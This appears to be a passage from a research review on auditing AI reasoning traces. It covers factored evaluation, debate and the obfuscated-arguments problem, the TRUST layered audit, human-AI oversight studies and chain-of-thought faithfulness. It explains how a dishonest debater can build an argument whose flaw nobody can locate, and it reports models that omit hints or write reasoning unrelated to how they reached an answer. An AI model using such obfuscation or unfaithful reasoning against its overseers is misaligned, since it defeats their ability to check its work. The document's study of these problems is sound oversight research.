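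Ought analysed 49 arguments with 207 steps in total, and at least four people judged each step. With the best settings, the method rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but passed only 10 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and they were extreme, because in effect the most sceptical judge decided whether a step passed. With a more moderate setting, the method passed 9 of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones, which is not much better than guessing. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

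The judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that passed. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the politics were the reason. In fact, the reviewer cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, which could not show that evidence was missing. A careful judge could have noticed the gap by checking that step alone, so it resembles the missing steps that Park and colleagues' online workers overlooked.

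Other mistakes did depend on text that the judges could not see. One argument was that a film was about high-school activists, and it quoted the reviewer calling them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence was scattered through the review, and no short quotation conveyed it. Limited context also hurt true claims. In six of the 12 that failed, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect, as when a reviewer implies over a whole paragraph that a film is good but never says so in one sentence.

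A simpler version of the experiment, with quotations directly under the main claim and no subclaims, did about as well, so the experiment doesn't show that finer splitting helps. Ought's staff also wrote both the claims and the arguments, and chose claims that suited the format.

In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe an earlier Ought experiment, from 2018, in which 103 programmers took turns on mathematical programming problems. Each had ten minutes before passing the notes and code to someone new. They solved four of the 40 problems they started, but many problems attracted only a few players, so this result is weak evidence of how well the method could work. A more informative case is a problem that passed through 41 people and still had a one-line bug in the code at the end. Every player could see all the code, but ten minutes was too short to understand both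 the problem and the program. One participant recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Auditors who receive more context will likewise need more time to use it.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Sometimes even a person with the whole argument and plenty of time cannot find the flaw. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. It appeared in tests of debate, a proposed way to supervise AI in which two systems argue for different answers before a human judge. The debaters break their disagreement into smaller claims, choose one to pursue, and repeat this until they reach a claim the judge can settle. When people debated physics problems in these tests, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither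 could say where.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that the number is prime. The debater divides the possible factors up to its square root into a million ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of the million claims is false. The honest debater knows this, but identifying the false claim would mean factoring the number. The claim about whichever range the judge examines will almost certainly be true.

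This example would probably not fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain why nobody can point to the error. Barnes and Christiano found no such giveaway in the physics arguments. Honest ones were also long, and a single error could invalidate them too.

They give a general recipe for such arguments. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, the conditional if A is true and A itself if it isn't, but nobody knows which. The debater can split each claim again in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false, and someone who checked 20 at random would have about a 2% chance of finding it.

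A layered audit has an advantage here because it checks every segment, so the false claim will reach an auditor, but the auditor may be unable to settle it. An auditor who sees an unproved claim that some range contains no factor can pass it as very probably true, which lets the false argument through, or reject it as unsupported. Always rejecting unsupported claims gives good protection, but it also blocks honest arguments that rest on an expert's experience. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justifiably confident about many more things than they could prove step by step to a layperson. In their honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to reach the right verdict, which they consider unreasonable to expect.

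### Making the author find the error

One reply is to require the model to write out the full argument in steps simple enough for a person to judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the written-out argument can be far too long for a model to produce, even when the model's own version is short.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes who has to find the flaw. A model called the prover answers a question and splits its argument into subclaims. A second model, the estimator, assigns a probability to each subclaim but doesn't have to identify which one is false. The prover then picks a subclaim and marks its probability as too high or too low, and the process repeats on that subclaim. At the end, a person judges one small claim. The prover receives a small reward at the start if its answer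 agrees with the estimator's opening estimate. After that, it is rewarded only for correctly identifying the direction of the estimator's errors, with larger rewards for larger errors.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, and neither model can identify the one that is false. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If it obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

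The theorem needs two assumptions to show that an honest prover wins. First, on nearly all questions, the prover must be able to correctly answer every subclaim that could come up. Second, the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot overturn the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

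Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. Overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead needs all ten of its subclaims, a single error overturns it, so ρ is 10. If exactly one of the ten is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, then every subclaim is 90% likely to be true but the conclusion certainly fails.

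The theorem has two parts, where d is the number of times the prover splits a claim:

- **Completeness:** under both assumptions, an honest prover can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, however powerful the estimator is.
- **Soundness:** against any prover, some estimator can hold the prover's average earnings to P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where P is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly. The estimator needs more computation as η gets smaller.

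With ρ at 4 and d at 3, an honest prover who is always right earns at least 0.0039, while one who is right 80% of the time earns at most 0.0031 plus η. Training that rewards the prover's earnings would therefore favour correct answers if η is much smaller than the gap between 0.0039 and 0.0031. Soundness requires neither assumption, so obfuscation does not help a dishonest prover, but a correct argument also loses if it is unstable.

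The estimator's computation grows quickly with q, the number of subclaims in each split. It includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The method also saves work over checking the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than q, so that the conclusion can hold even if some subclaims are false. Many reasoning traces are chains in which every step is necessary, and the method saves little work on these. The theory is also not yet settled. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability differently.

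The protocol is a way to train models, and an outside auditor with a finished trace has no prover to question. But auditors could use probabilities as the protocol does. A list of passes hides small doubts about individual segments. If auditors reported those doubts as percentages, a program could add them up, though the total would be useful only if the percentages were accurate.

### How much an auditor should see

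To protect developers' trade secrets, TRUST encrypts each segment separately and gives an auditor the keys only to the assigned segment and the segments it directly relies on. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some errors spanning several segments may escape detection because each segment looks valid on its own. They argue that tracking dependencies in the graph reduces the problem.

In the vaccine trace, if the segment about the fridge relies directly on the segment about the order, its auditor will see that a unit is ten vials. But if a segment between them adds a reserve of half a month's supply and concludes that the clinic must store 90 units, that segment becomes the fridge segment's only parent. It does not define a unit, so the auditor again has to guess how many vials a unit contains.

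| Error | Can an auditor see it from the segment and its parents? | What the auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Misread problem | Only if the question is a parent | The original question |
| Omitted case | Only if one segment draws on all the cases | A full list of the cases |
| Changed meaning | Only if a parent contains the definition | Every passage that uses the term |
| Conflict | Only if one segment relies directly on the other | Both segments together |
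| Accumulated doubt | No | Estimates of doubt for all segments |

A good compromise is to send each segment with the original question, the definitions of its terms and any assumptions it relies on. For the fridge segment, one extra line saying that a unit is ten vials would be enough. This context reveals some of the developer's reasoning, but much less than the full trace would. Giving every auditor the full trace would solve most of the problem, but it would defeat the purpose of dividing the trace.

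A few auditors could also read everything under a confidentiality agreement, or a model could do so on the developer's own computers. The model check protects secrets well, but outsiders have to trust that the developer ran it properly. If a model is openly available, anyone can generate its traces, so hiding them from auditors protects very little and makes errors harder to catch. For a medical system, I expect most hospitals to care more about a missed error than about a developer's trade secrets.

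### Checking links, coverage and the whole trace

Huang and colleagues propose a "Telephone Test" for messages between AI agents. It checks for altered values, shifted meanings, invented details and lost information by comparing what one agent sent with what the next one used. The same test could apply to the arrows in a trace's dependency graph. One auditor would read the segments at both ends of an arrow and decide whether the later segment uses the result in the sense the earlier one established.

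This would still miss the vaccine error when the reserve segment comes in between, because neither link puts the definition next to its misuse. A program could help by collecting every passage that mentions "unit" and sending them all to one auditor. Finding conflicts between unrelated segments is more expensive. A trace of 100 segments has 4,950 pairs, so at TRUST's price of one to ten cents per model check, comparing them all would cost roughly $50 to $500. Comparing only segments about the same subject would be cheaper but could miss some conflicts.

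Barnes and Christiano use cross-examination to catch debaters who change what they mean. They propose saving a copy of a model when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of the rest of the debate, so it cannot adapt its answer to later arguments. An auditor with access to the model could similarly stop it after the segment about the order, ask what a unit is, and ask again after the segment about the fridge. Different answers would be a reason to look more closely, though a model might answer inconsistently about a term it had used correctly.

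Auditors can use a checklist to find omitted cases. One auditor lists what a complete answer must contain, preferably before reading the trace, so that its structure doesn't influence the list. Another then matches each item to a segment. For the stroke score, the list would have eight rules, and the missing one would be obvious. Huang and colleagues mention "completeness auditing" to confirm that a proof covers all cases and skips no steps, but they do not specify how it would work. A checklist is easy to write for a standard medical score and much harder for a new research problem, where the person writing it may omit the same case the model did.

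Finally, someone can read the whole trace, or a list of its segments' conclusions if the trace is too long. This reader should have a few narrow questions, such as whether the trace answers the question asked, and whether the answer would follow if every segment were true. Barnes and Christiano added a question like the second to their debates because a set of true claims can still be misleading. That question is not a reliable safeguard alone, since Ought's judges answered a very similar question and often overlooked missing evidence. A reader of the whole trace also cannot replace the segment auditors, because Wang and colleagues' models missed many defects when judging alone.

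To measure how well these remedies work, developers would need whole test traces that fail even though every segment looks sound. Ordinary test segments are not enough, because no single segment shows these errors. Developers could make the test traces by, for example, changing a definition halfway through good ones, and then count how often the audit still passes them.

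## Tests of the full layered audit

Most evidence so far concerns one part of an audit at a time. In 2025, Huang and colleagues ran three experiments that combined several parts of TRUST, but people seem to have taken part only in the last one.

### Two hundred labelled traces

The first experiment used 200 traces from a labelled version of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The labels mark each step and each final answer as right or wrong. Huang and colleagues compared TRUST with six fairly small language models judging alone and with four ways of combining models' votes. They then simulated corrupt auditors by reversing 5% to 20% of the votes on segments.

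| Method | Accuracy, no votes reversed | Accuracy, 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TRUST | 72.4% | 63.4% (± 3.8) |
| Majority vote | 68.7% | 61.4% (± 1.1) |
| Best single model, DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.7% | 60.5% (± 1.0) |
| Unanimous vote | 45.6% | 47.4% (± 1.0) |

TRUST is modestly more accurate than majority voting, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the gain came from catching more flaws or raising fewer false alarms. The comparison also lacks a baseline that approves every segment. If 70% to 85% of the segments were sound, as Huang and colleagues expect in general, an auditor who approved them all without reading them would be about as accurate as TRUST, or more accurate.

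In Huang and colleagues' figures, TRUST's advantage over majority voting shrinks from 3.7 to 2.0 percentage points as corruption increases, although they write that it widens.

The losses also look like the result of something simpler than an attack on a committee. If a method is right with probability a, and someone reverses a random share c of its finished verdicts, its new accuracy is

a(1 − c) + (1 − a)c.

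For TRUST at 20% corruption, this formula gives 0.724 × 0.8 + 0.276 × 0.2, or 63.4%, which matches the reported figure. It reproduces every result in the experiment to within half a percentage point, including the slight improvement in unanimous voting, which was wrong more often than right before any corruption.

A committee that outvoted its corrupt members would lose less accuracy than this. Suppose five independent auditors are each right 80% of the time and decide by majority. Reversing a fifth of the individual votes lowers the committee's accuracy from 94% to 81%, while reversing a fifth of its final verdicts lowers it to 77%. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that voting protected TRUST from corruption.

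TRUST's audit was 72.4% accurate. Huang and colleagues (2026) describe this as raising the reliability of open-source models from 45% to 72.4%, but the figure measures the accuracy of the audit, not of the models it checks. The 45% most closely matches the score of unanimous voting, the weakest method in the comparison.

### The bias test

The second experiment tested whether auditors favour their own work. Two models, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and GPT-OSS-20B, wrote traces for 200 questions in four domains. Huang and colleagues measured a model's bias as the share of its own traces it approved minus the share of the other model's traces it approved.

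GPT-OSS-20B was the most accurate auditor, at 60.9%, but had a bias of +44.4 points. TRUST was 34.1% accurate, ahead of three voting methods that scored between 16.9% and 30.5%. Huang and colleagues conclude that TRUST avoids the trade-off between accuracy and bias.

The data don't support this well. TRUST has no bias score because its committee wrote none of the traces and so had none of its own to favour. It could still favour one of the two models, and a proper test would compare how often it passes equally sound traces from each. Qwen-7B, a single model that also wrote none of the traces, beat TRUST with a score of 38.4%.

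The +44.4 may not be favouritism either. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored −11.3, so it too approved more of GPT-OSS-20B's traces than of its own. GPT-OSS-20B is more than ten times as large, so its traces may have been better, and the bias score doesn't adjust for quality. Huang and colleagues also report an average bias of +5.5 for single models, which is misleading because they count four models without a score as zero. The average of the two measured scores is +16.6.

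TRUST's accuracy of 34.1% is hard to interpret. If each verdict is a pass or a fail, guessing at random would be right half the time, and reversing all of TRUST's verdicts would give an accuracy of 65.9%, higher than any method in the test achieved.

### Fifteen students and ten school problems

Only the third experiment clearly used programs, models and people together. Huang and colleagues recruited 15 doctoral students in computer science to audit solutions to ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic questions. DeepSeek-R1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B generated the traces.

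The results use two measures, F1 and the Brier score. If P is the share of flags that are right and R is the share of flaws caught, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The Brier score is for verdicts that come with a probability. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 or 0. A perfect score is 0, and answering "50%" every time gives 0.25.

| Audit | F1 (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
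|---|---|---|
| Single models reading the whole trace | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.49 to 0.89 |
| People alone | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| TRUST with its dependency graph | 0.89 | 0.074 |
| TRUST with random or fixed-length cuts | 0.40 | 0.49 |

Ten problems and two models give at most 20 traces, and probably few were flawed, since the problems are easy. With numbers this small, a few verdicts can decide the result. If five traces were flawed, an audit that caught four and raised no false alarms would have an F1 of 0.89, while people who caught all five but raised three false alarms would have an F1 of 0.77.

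Some of TRUST's advantage on the Brier score may come from averaging. An auditor who gives only yes-or-no verdicts and is right 70% of the time scores 0.30. If a large group of such auditors reports the share of votes on each side, the right verdict gets a probability of about 70% each time, and the score falls to 0.09 even though no individual has become better at finding errors.

Huang and colleagues also tried random segments of two to six sentences, fixed segments of two, and fixed segments of five to seven. All three versions had an F1 of 0.40 and a Brier score of 0.49, which they take as evidence for the dependency graph. But they note that all three versions used GPT-OSS-20B, and they don't make clear whether the students also judged those segments. If the model replaced the students, the gap between 0.89 and 0.40 may have little to do with where the cuts fell. A fair test would have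 the same auditors judge both the graph-based segments and the random or fixed ones.

The trial shows that people can work with segments from TRUST's graph, and the high score is encouraging for short, easy traces, but it provides very little evidence about miss rates. Even if the audit had caught five out of five flaws, a true miss rate of 45% would still be consistent with that result at the 95% confidence level. Recruiting more students would not help much, because they would all be judging the same few flaws.

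The 2026 version mentions human studies with 30 participants instead of 15, but gives the same F1 (0.89) and Brier score (0.074). Huang and colleagues do not describe a second trial. If another 15 people had taken part, both scores would be unlikely to stay exactly the same, so the figure of 30 may be a mistake.

### Results for agents, and the time an audit takes

Huang and colleagues also report results for teams of AI agents. TRUST identified the root cause of a failure in 70% of cases, compared with 54% to 63% for other methods, and repairing only the affected work saved 60% of the tokens. On two sets of multi-step tasks, WebArena and AgentBench, agents that needed approval for sensitive actions took harmful actions 0.4% of the time, down from 8.2%. Their success rate rose from 67.3% to 71.8%.

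These effects are larger than those for reasoning traces, but the paper has no section on how the experiments worked. The average delay was 340 milliseconds, but the paper estimates that an audit by programs and models takes 7.5 seconds, so most actions probably did not go through a full audit.

The speed of a trace audit is also uncertain. In 2025, Huang and colleagues wrote that a general-purpose model can take 30 to 90 seconds for each of the five stages of building the graph, or up to seven and a half minutes in total. The 2026 estimate for building the graph is 2.1 seconds.

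### People and models as error finders

Other researchers have compared people, models and the two together, though not on segments of reasoning traces. An early example, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and other contractors reviewed the code with or without a CriticGPT critique to start from. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

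CriticGPT alone caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors alone. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many as it did alone, but their reviews contained fewer imaginary bugs. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. The people in this team therefore helped mainly by removing false alarms, which is important in an audit that requires every segment to pass, because one false alarm can fail the whole trace.

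Such results are not typical. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies, which found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Three more recent studies of AI oversight help explain when combining the two works.

The most successful test was at Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers and a model with a search engine check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. When confidence was 62% or lower, the workers' majority verdict replaced the model's.

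In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a similar method with GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) then collected 3,957 items for safety-related tasks, such as spotting dangerous plans by AI agents, and had 416 people judge them. They chose material on which both people and models make mistakes.

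| Study | People alone (majority or plurality) | Model alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3%, or 91.3% when people saw the model's evidence |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | 62.5% | 65.3% | On average 0.3 points below the better of the two |

The combination worked for Jain and colleagues because the model's confidence helped predict whether it was right. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was low, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the workers 71.3%. The reported gain may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

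In the study by Xu and colleagues, the model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which items those were. A better method of choosing those items could have gained several points, but the study's method gained 0.4 points.

Shi and colleagues measured how much a perfect method of choosing between human and AI answers could gain. People were right and Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, while the reverse was true on 15.5%. Always choosing correctly between them would raise accuracy from Claude's 65.3% to 78.0%. The researchers tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the rule that worked best on the test items for each combination, the average result was slightly worse than relying on the better source alone. Deciding which segments to escalate in a layered audit poses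 the same problem.

### What happens when people see the model's answer

Giving people help from a model can make them worse at catching that model's mistakes. Shi and colleagues showed some participants three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and without its confidence. On items that Sonnet got wrong, people working alone were right 36.7% of the time, but people with this help were right only 20.6%. The help made people more accurate on items that Sonnet got right, so overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it, which hid the loss of corrections.

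A second kind of help had a similar effect. Gemini divided the task into parts, and people reviewed or answered them. Accuracy on items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The drops are large, but the researchers can't prove that the help caused them because of how they assigned participants. People also recognised 89.7% of one set of unsafe plans unaided, but 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help.

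The effect of help on workers' accuracy depends on its form. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help against none, on sentences where the model's confidence was low. When the model was wrong, workers who saw its reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided workers. Workers who saw only its search results and selected quotations did better than unaided workers when it was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). But once the workers had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy.

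These results support hiding a lower tier's verdict from people until they have voted, though they could still see the evidence behind it. TRUST's repair process might break this rule if auditors of the repaired segment can read the earlier criticism.

Dividing a task can also remove what people need to see. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split difficult items into smaller questions and pass the uncertain ones to people. This raised people's accuracy by 10 to 25 percentage points on three sets of questions about facts, long texts and expert knowledge. It made no difference on any of the three sets about deception. The researchers suggest that the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about, while the task was to decide whether somebody in it was being deceptive.

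### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests a layered audit on the material it is meant for. TRUST's human trial used short arithmetic solutions, and the other studies did not combine segments and committees with a rule for merging verdicts. A convincing experiment would need long, difficult traces from current models, with flaws that experts had already located. Some of the flawed traces should end in correct answers, and some should fail only because of an omitted case or a conflict between distant segments.

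Natural errors would be the best test, but finding them takes much more expert time than planting errors. To keep planted bugs from being too obvious, McAleese and colleagues had contractors check that a model overlooked each one in at least one of three attempts. These bugs were harder for people to find than bugs that reviewers had already caught in ordinary work. A mixture of natural and planted errors would show whether the audit handles both.

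The test should include all three tiers, with committees and escalation working as they would in ordinary use. The researchers should fix every threshold on a separate set of traces before the test. They should compare the layered audit with at least three simpler methods that have the same budget: the best single model reading the whole trace, several runs of that model, and experts working without AI. They should also run the full audit with the same auditors but with traces cut at random, which would settle the question TRUST's third experiment left open.

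Researchers should report misses and false alarms separately, both for segments and for whole traces, and list misses by type of error. With 100 flawed traces, a measured miss rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Testing 100 sound traces would measure the false alarm rate about as precisely. Researchers should also record what each tier changed. If people overturn 50 of the models' verdicts and 30 of those changes are wrong, the human tier has made the audit worse, even if the audit still beats a single model.

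## Whether the written trace shows how the model reached its answer

The sound stroke trace would pass a layered audit even if the model had recognised a textbook patient and never used the eight rules. Researchers at Anthropic found a similar mismatch when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model got the answer partly by looking up memorised patterns for numbers of about that size, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding digits and carrying the one. An auditor reading that explanation would rightly approve the method but learn nothing about the lookup. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that a trace alone cannot explain a model's answer.

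A model can also write down a wrong step and still reach the correct answer. In another of their examples, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. It wrongly calculates the long side as 16 cm, which would make the perimeter 33 cm, but then adds "13" without comment and gets the correct total of 30 cm.

### Three ways to test a trace

The simplest test is to cut the trace short. For example, a researcher stops an eight-step trace after the third step, makes the model answer immediately, and compares that answer with the original. If the two match, the model did not need the last five steps.

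A second test is to change or remove one step. When researchers deleted the line "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, it still answered 12. The model may still have used that line in the original run, because it may have several ways to reach an answer and use another when one is blocked. Barez and colleagues add that an edited trace may look unlike anything the model would write, so the answer may change because the text is odd.

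In the third test, a researcher asks a multiple-choice question twice, the second time adding a hint that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the trace mentions the hint. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

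These rates depend on the model and the hint. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, told a DeepSeek model that an expert favoured a wrong option, and 73% of the traces in a small selected set mentioned the expert. A missing mention is also ambiguous. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work arguing that the trace may merely be incomplete, because the model could write only a limited amount. Even a high rate of mentions would not establish that the traces show how the model reached its answers, since the other steps could still have played no part.

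In their main method, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restart a model 50 times from each point in its own trace and count how often it reaches its original answer. This requires no edits or hints. A lasting jump in the count after a step means the step mattered. On mathematics problems, only about 2% of the steps written by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, shifted the probability of reaching the original answer by more than ten percentage points.

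Another experiment combined this method with hints, using questions about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. At least one step mattered in 58% of the traces without a hint and in 15% of those with one. In most of the hinted cases, the answer was close to certain before the reasoning began.

### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examined the internal activity of nine open models as they worked through seven sets of reasoning problems. At the end of each written step, they converted this activity into probabilities for the next word, a technique called the logit lens. If the correct answer had a probability above 30%, they counted the model as committed to it. They then checked whether the text had stated that answer yet.

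The two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. The team recorded 168,302 mismatches and sorted them into overlapping types. In one type, which covered 58.0% of the mismatches, the internal signal had stabilised and the model went on writing what looked like deliberation.

Two further tests suggest that much of this text did not help the model reach its answer. Replacing it with other text changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy more. Cutting the trace off at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step. This fits with the answer already being settled by then, since a random cut will often come too early.

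The 61.9% figure is less reliable than the results of these tests. The text counted as reaching the answer once the correct answer appeared anywhere in it, so a model that merely listed an option could seem to have chosen it. The logit lens may also miss answers that a model represents in a more complicated way. The models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier systems probably have.

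An auditor can't easily pick out the idle steps by reading. Three language models that saw only the text classified 82% of the inspected cases differently from the internal signal.

### Harder tasks and the influence of the trace

The trace seems to have more influence on the answer when the task is hard for the model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) began with questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps. They put an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. The model could ignore the error, notice and correct it, or carry it through to a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model carried it through.

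| Model | Grade-school mathematics | General knowledge | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The first column is not fully comparable with the others, because its errors were altered numbers or operations, while the others used false statements. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations on Gemma. False statements in grade-school problems carried through 6.5% of the time, and altered numbers in a hard arithmetic task 64.5%. Task difficulty mattered more than the kind of error.

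The 40.9% is probably too high. When two people checked a random sample of Gemma's continuations, the error had carried through in 24% of the hard reasoning cases, 15% of the knowledge cases and none of the grade-school ones. The order is the same, but the gap between the last two test sets is much smaller. But all of these figures leave out cases where the model noticed the error and corrected it, which also show that it was using its trace. Such corrections are hard to count. Among the cases where Gemma did not carry the error through, the model that sorted them classed between 4% and 89% as simply ignoring it, depending on its instructions. The instructions that gave 89% best matched the two human checkers' judgement, so open corrections were probably uncommon.

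The distilled DeepSeek model is the exception in the table because it rarely followed a planted error, even on hard tasks. Its training as a reasoning model seems to have taught it to check its own work.

Du and colleagues found a similar pattern by restarting models. Almost every trace on hard competition problems had at least one step that mattered, but far fewer traces on easy problems did. The results of Li, Yang and colleagues seem to conflict with this, since the timing of text and internal signal agreed least where writing out the reasoning helped accuracy most. That correlation was moderate (−0.42) and depended heavily on one set of planning problems. Both findings could be true of the same trace if its early steps determine the answer and the later ones have little effect on it. In Jia and Mu's experiment, errors a quarter of the way through a trace carried through 33.5% of the time,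 compared with 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through.

### Right answers from invalid traces

The physics solutions and other examples at the start showed that right answers can follow bad steps, but people or models had to judge those steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial word problems for which a program can check the whole trace. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and of organs in each manatee, then asks for the total number of organs. The program checks that the trace defines every quantity before using it, uses the known correct inputs for each step, does the arithmetic correctly and ends with the quantity in question.

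The team trained a small model from scratch, only on valid traces of up to 15 operations, and then gave it longer problems. At 15 operations, 0.5% of the right answers had invalid traces. At 20 the share was 7.5%, and at 23 it was 31.6%. The full results for 4,096 problems with 23 operations were:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid trace | 1,626 | 109 |
| Invalid trace | 750 | 1,611 |

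Of the 750 invalid traces that accompanied right answers, 352 were so garbled that the program could not parse them, which any auditor would notice. But 384 were well formed, with correct arithmetic, and failed only because they did not match the problem. Usually a step used the wrong quantity. In 234 of these cases the step still produced the right value, often because the wrong quantity happened to equal the right one, and in 119 a later multiplication by zero cancelled the mistake.

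Such luck is unusually common here because the problems use only the numbers 0 to 22, starting again from 0 after 22, so the 31.6% is a poor guide to ordinary mathematics. The rise from 0.5% is more informative, because nobody had given the model any reason to hide its reasoning or any bad examples to copy. A developer who finds that traces are valid on familiar problems can't assume they will be valid on harder ones.

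The table also supports checking traces, since 94% of the valid ones led to a right answer, compared with 32% of the invalid ones. The other 109 valid traces led to a wrong answer because the program did not check whether a step should add or multiply.

In a further experiment, the team trained models on traces that belonged to other problems. These models answered 82% of problems of up to 15 operations correctly, though every trace they wrote was invalid. A model trained to answer without a trace scored 88%, so the borrowed traces did not help. But when the first 30% of the sentences in each trace were scrambled, the model got 75% of the 15-operation problems right, against 25% without a trace, so unreadable text can evidently help a model compute.

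Puduppully and colleagues say that none of this measures faithfulness. A model may have reasoned well internally but written a poor trace.

### What readers believe caused each step

People who draw a dependency graph may believe they are mapping how the model worked. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell how the model worked. They took traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on grade-school problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed substantially, the removed sentence had influenced it.

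Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. For each question, they saw a trace up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. They had to pick the only marked sentence whose removal would change the target, and they were shown how the changed target would begin. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Spending longer on a question did not help, nor did a scientific education or experience with AI.

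Agreement between readers was not much of a guide either. On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same sentence, and that choice was right only about 40% of the time. (The abstract gives 42%.)

The individual questions help explain why. In one problem, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20, and the target sentence multiplies 4 by 20. Most people picked the sentence that introduces the "four times". The calculation needs that fact, but the model had repeated it just before the target, so removing the first mention changed nothing. The right choice was "Seattle has 20 sheep." In another question, the target was "Wait, is that right?", and the sentence that influenced it was the opening "Okay, let's see."

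The participants often gave a sensible answer to a different question, namely which sentence logically supports the target. That question is the one that matters for a dependency graph in an audit. Lee and colleagues' annotators agreed closely on such arrows, and nothing in Levy and colleagues' results suggests that they were wrong about the logic. A graph based on removals would be worse for checking an argument, because it would leave out any premise that the trace repeats. Du and colleagues make a related point about logical puzzles, where a step can be essential to the argument but make no measurable difference because the model would have reached the right answer anyway.

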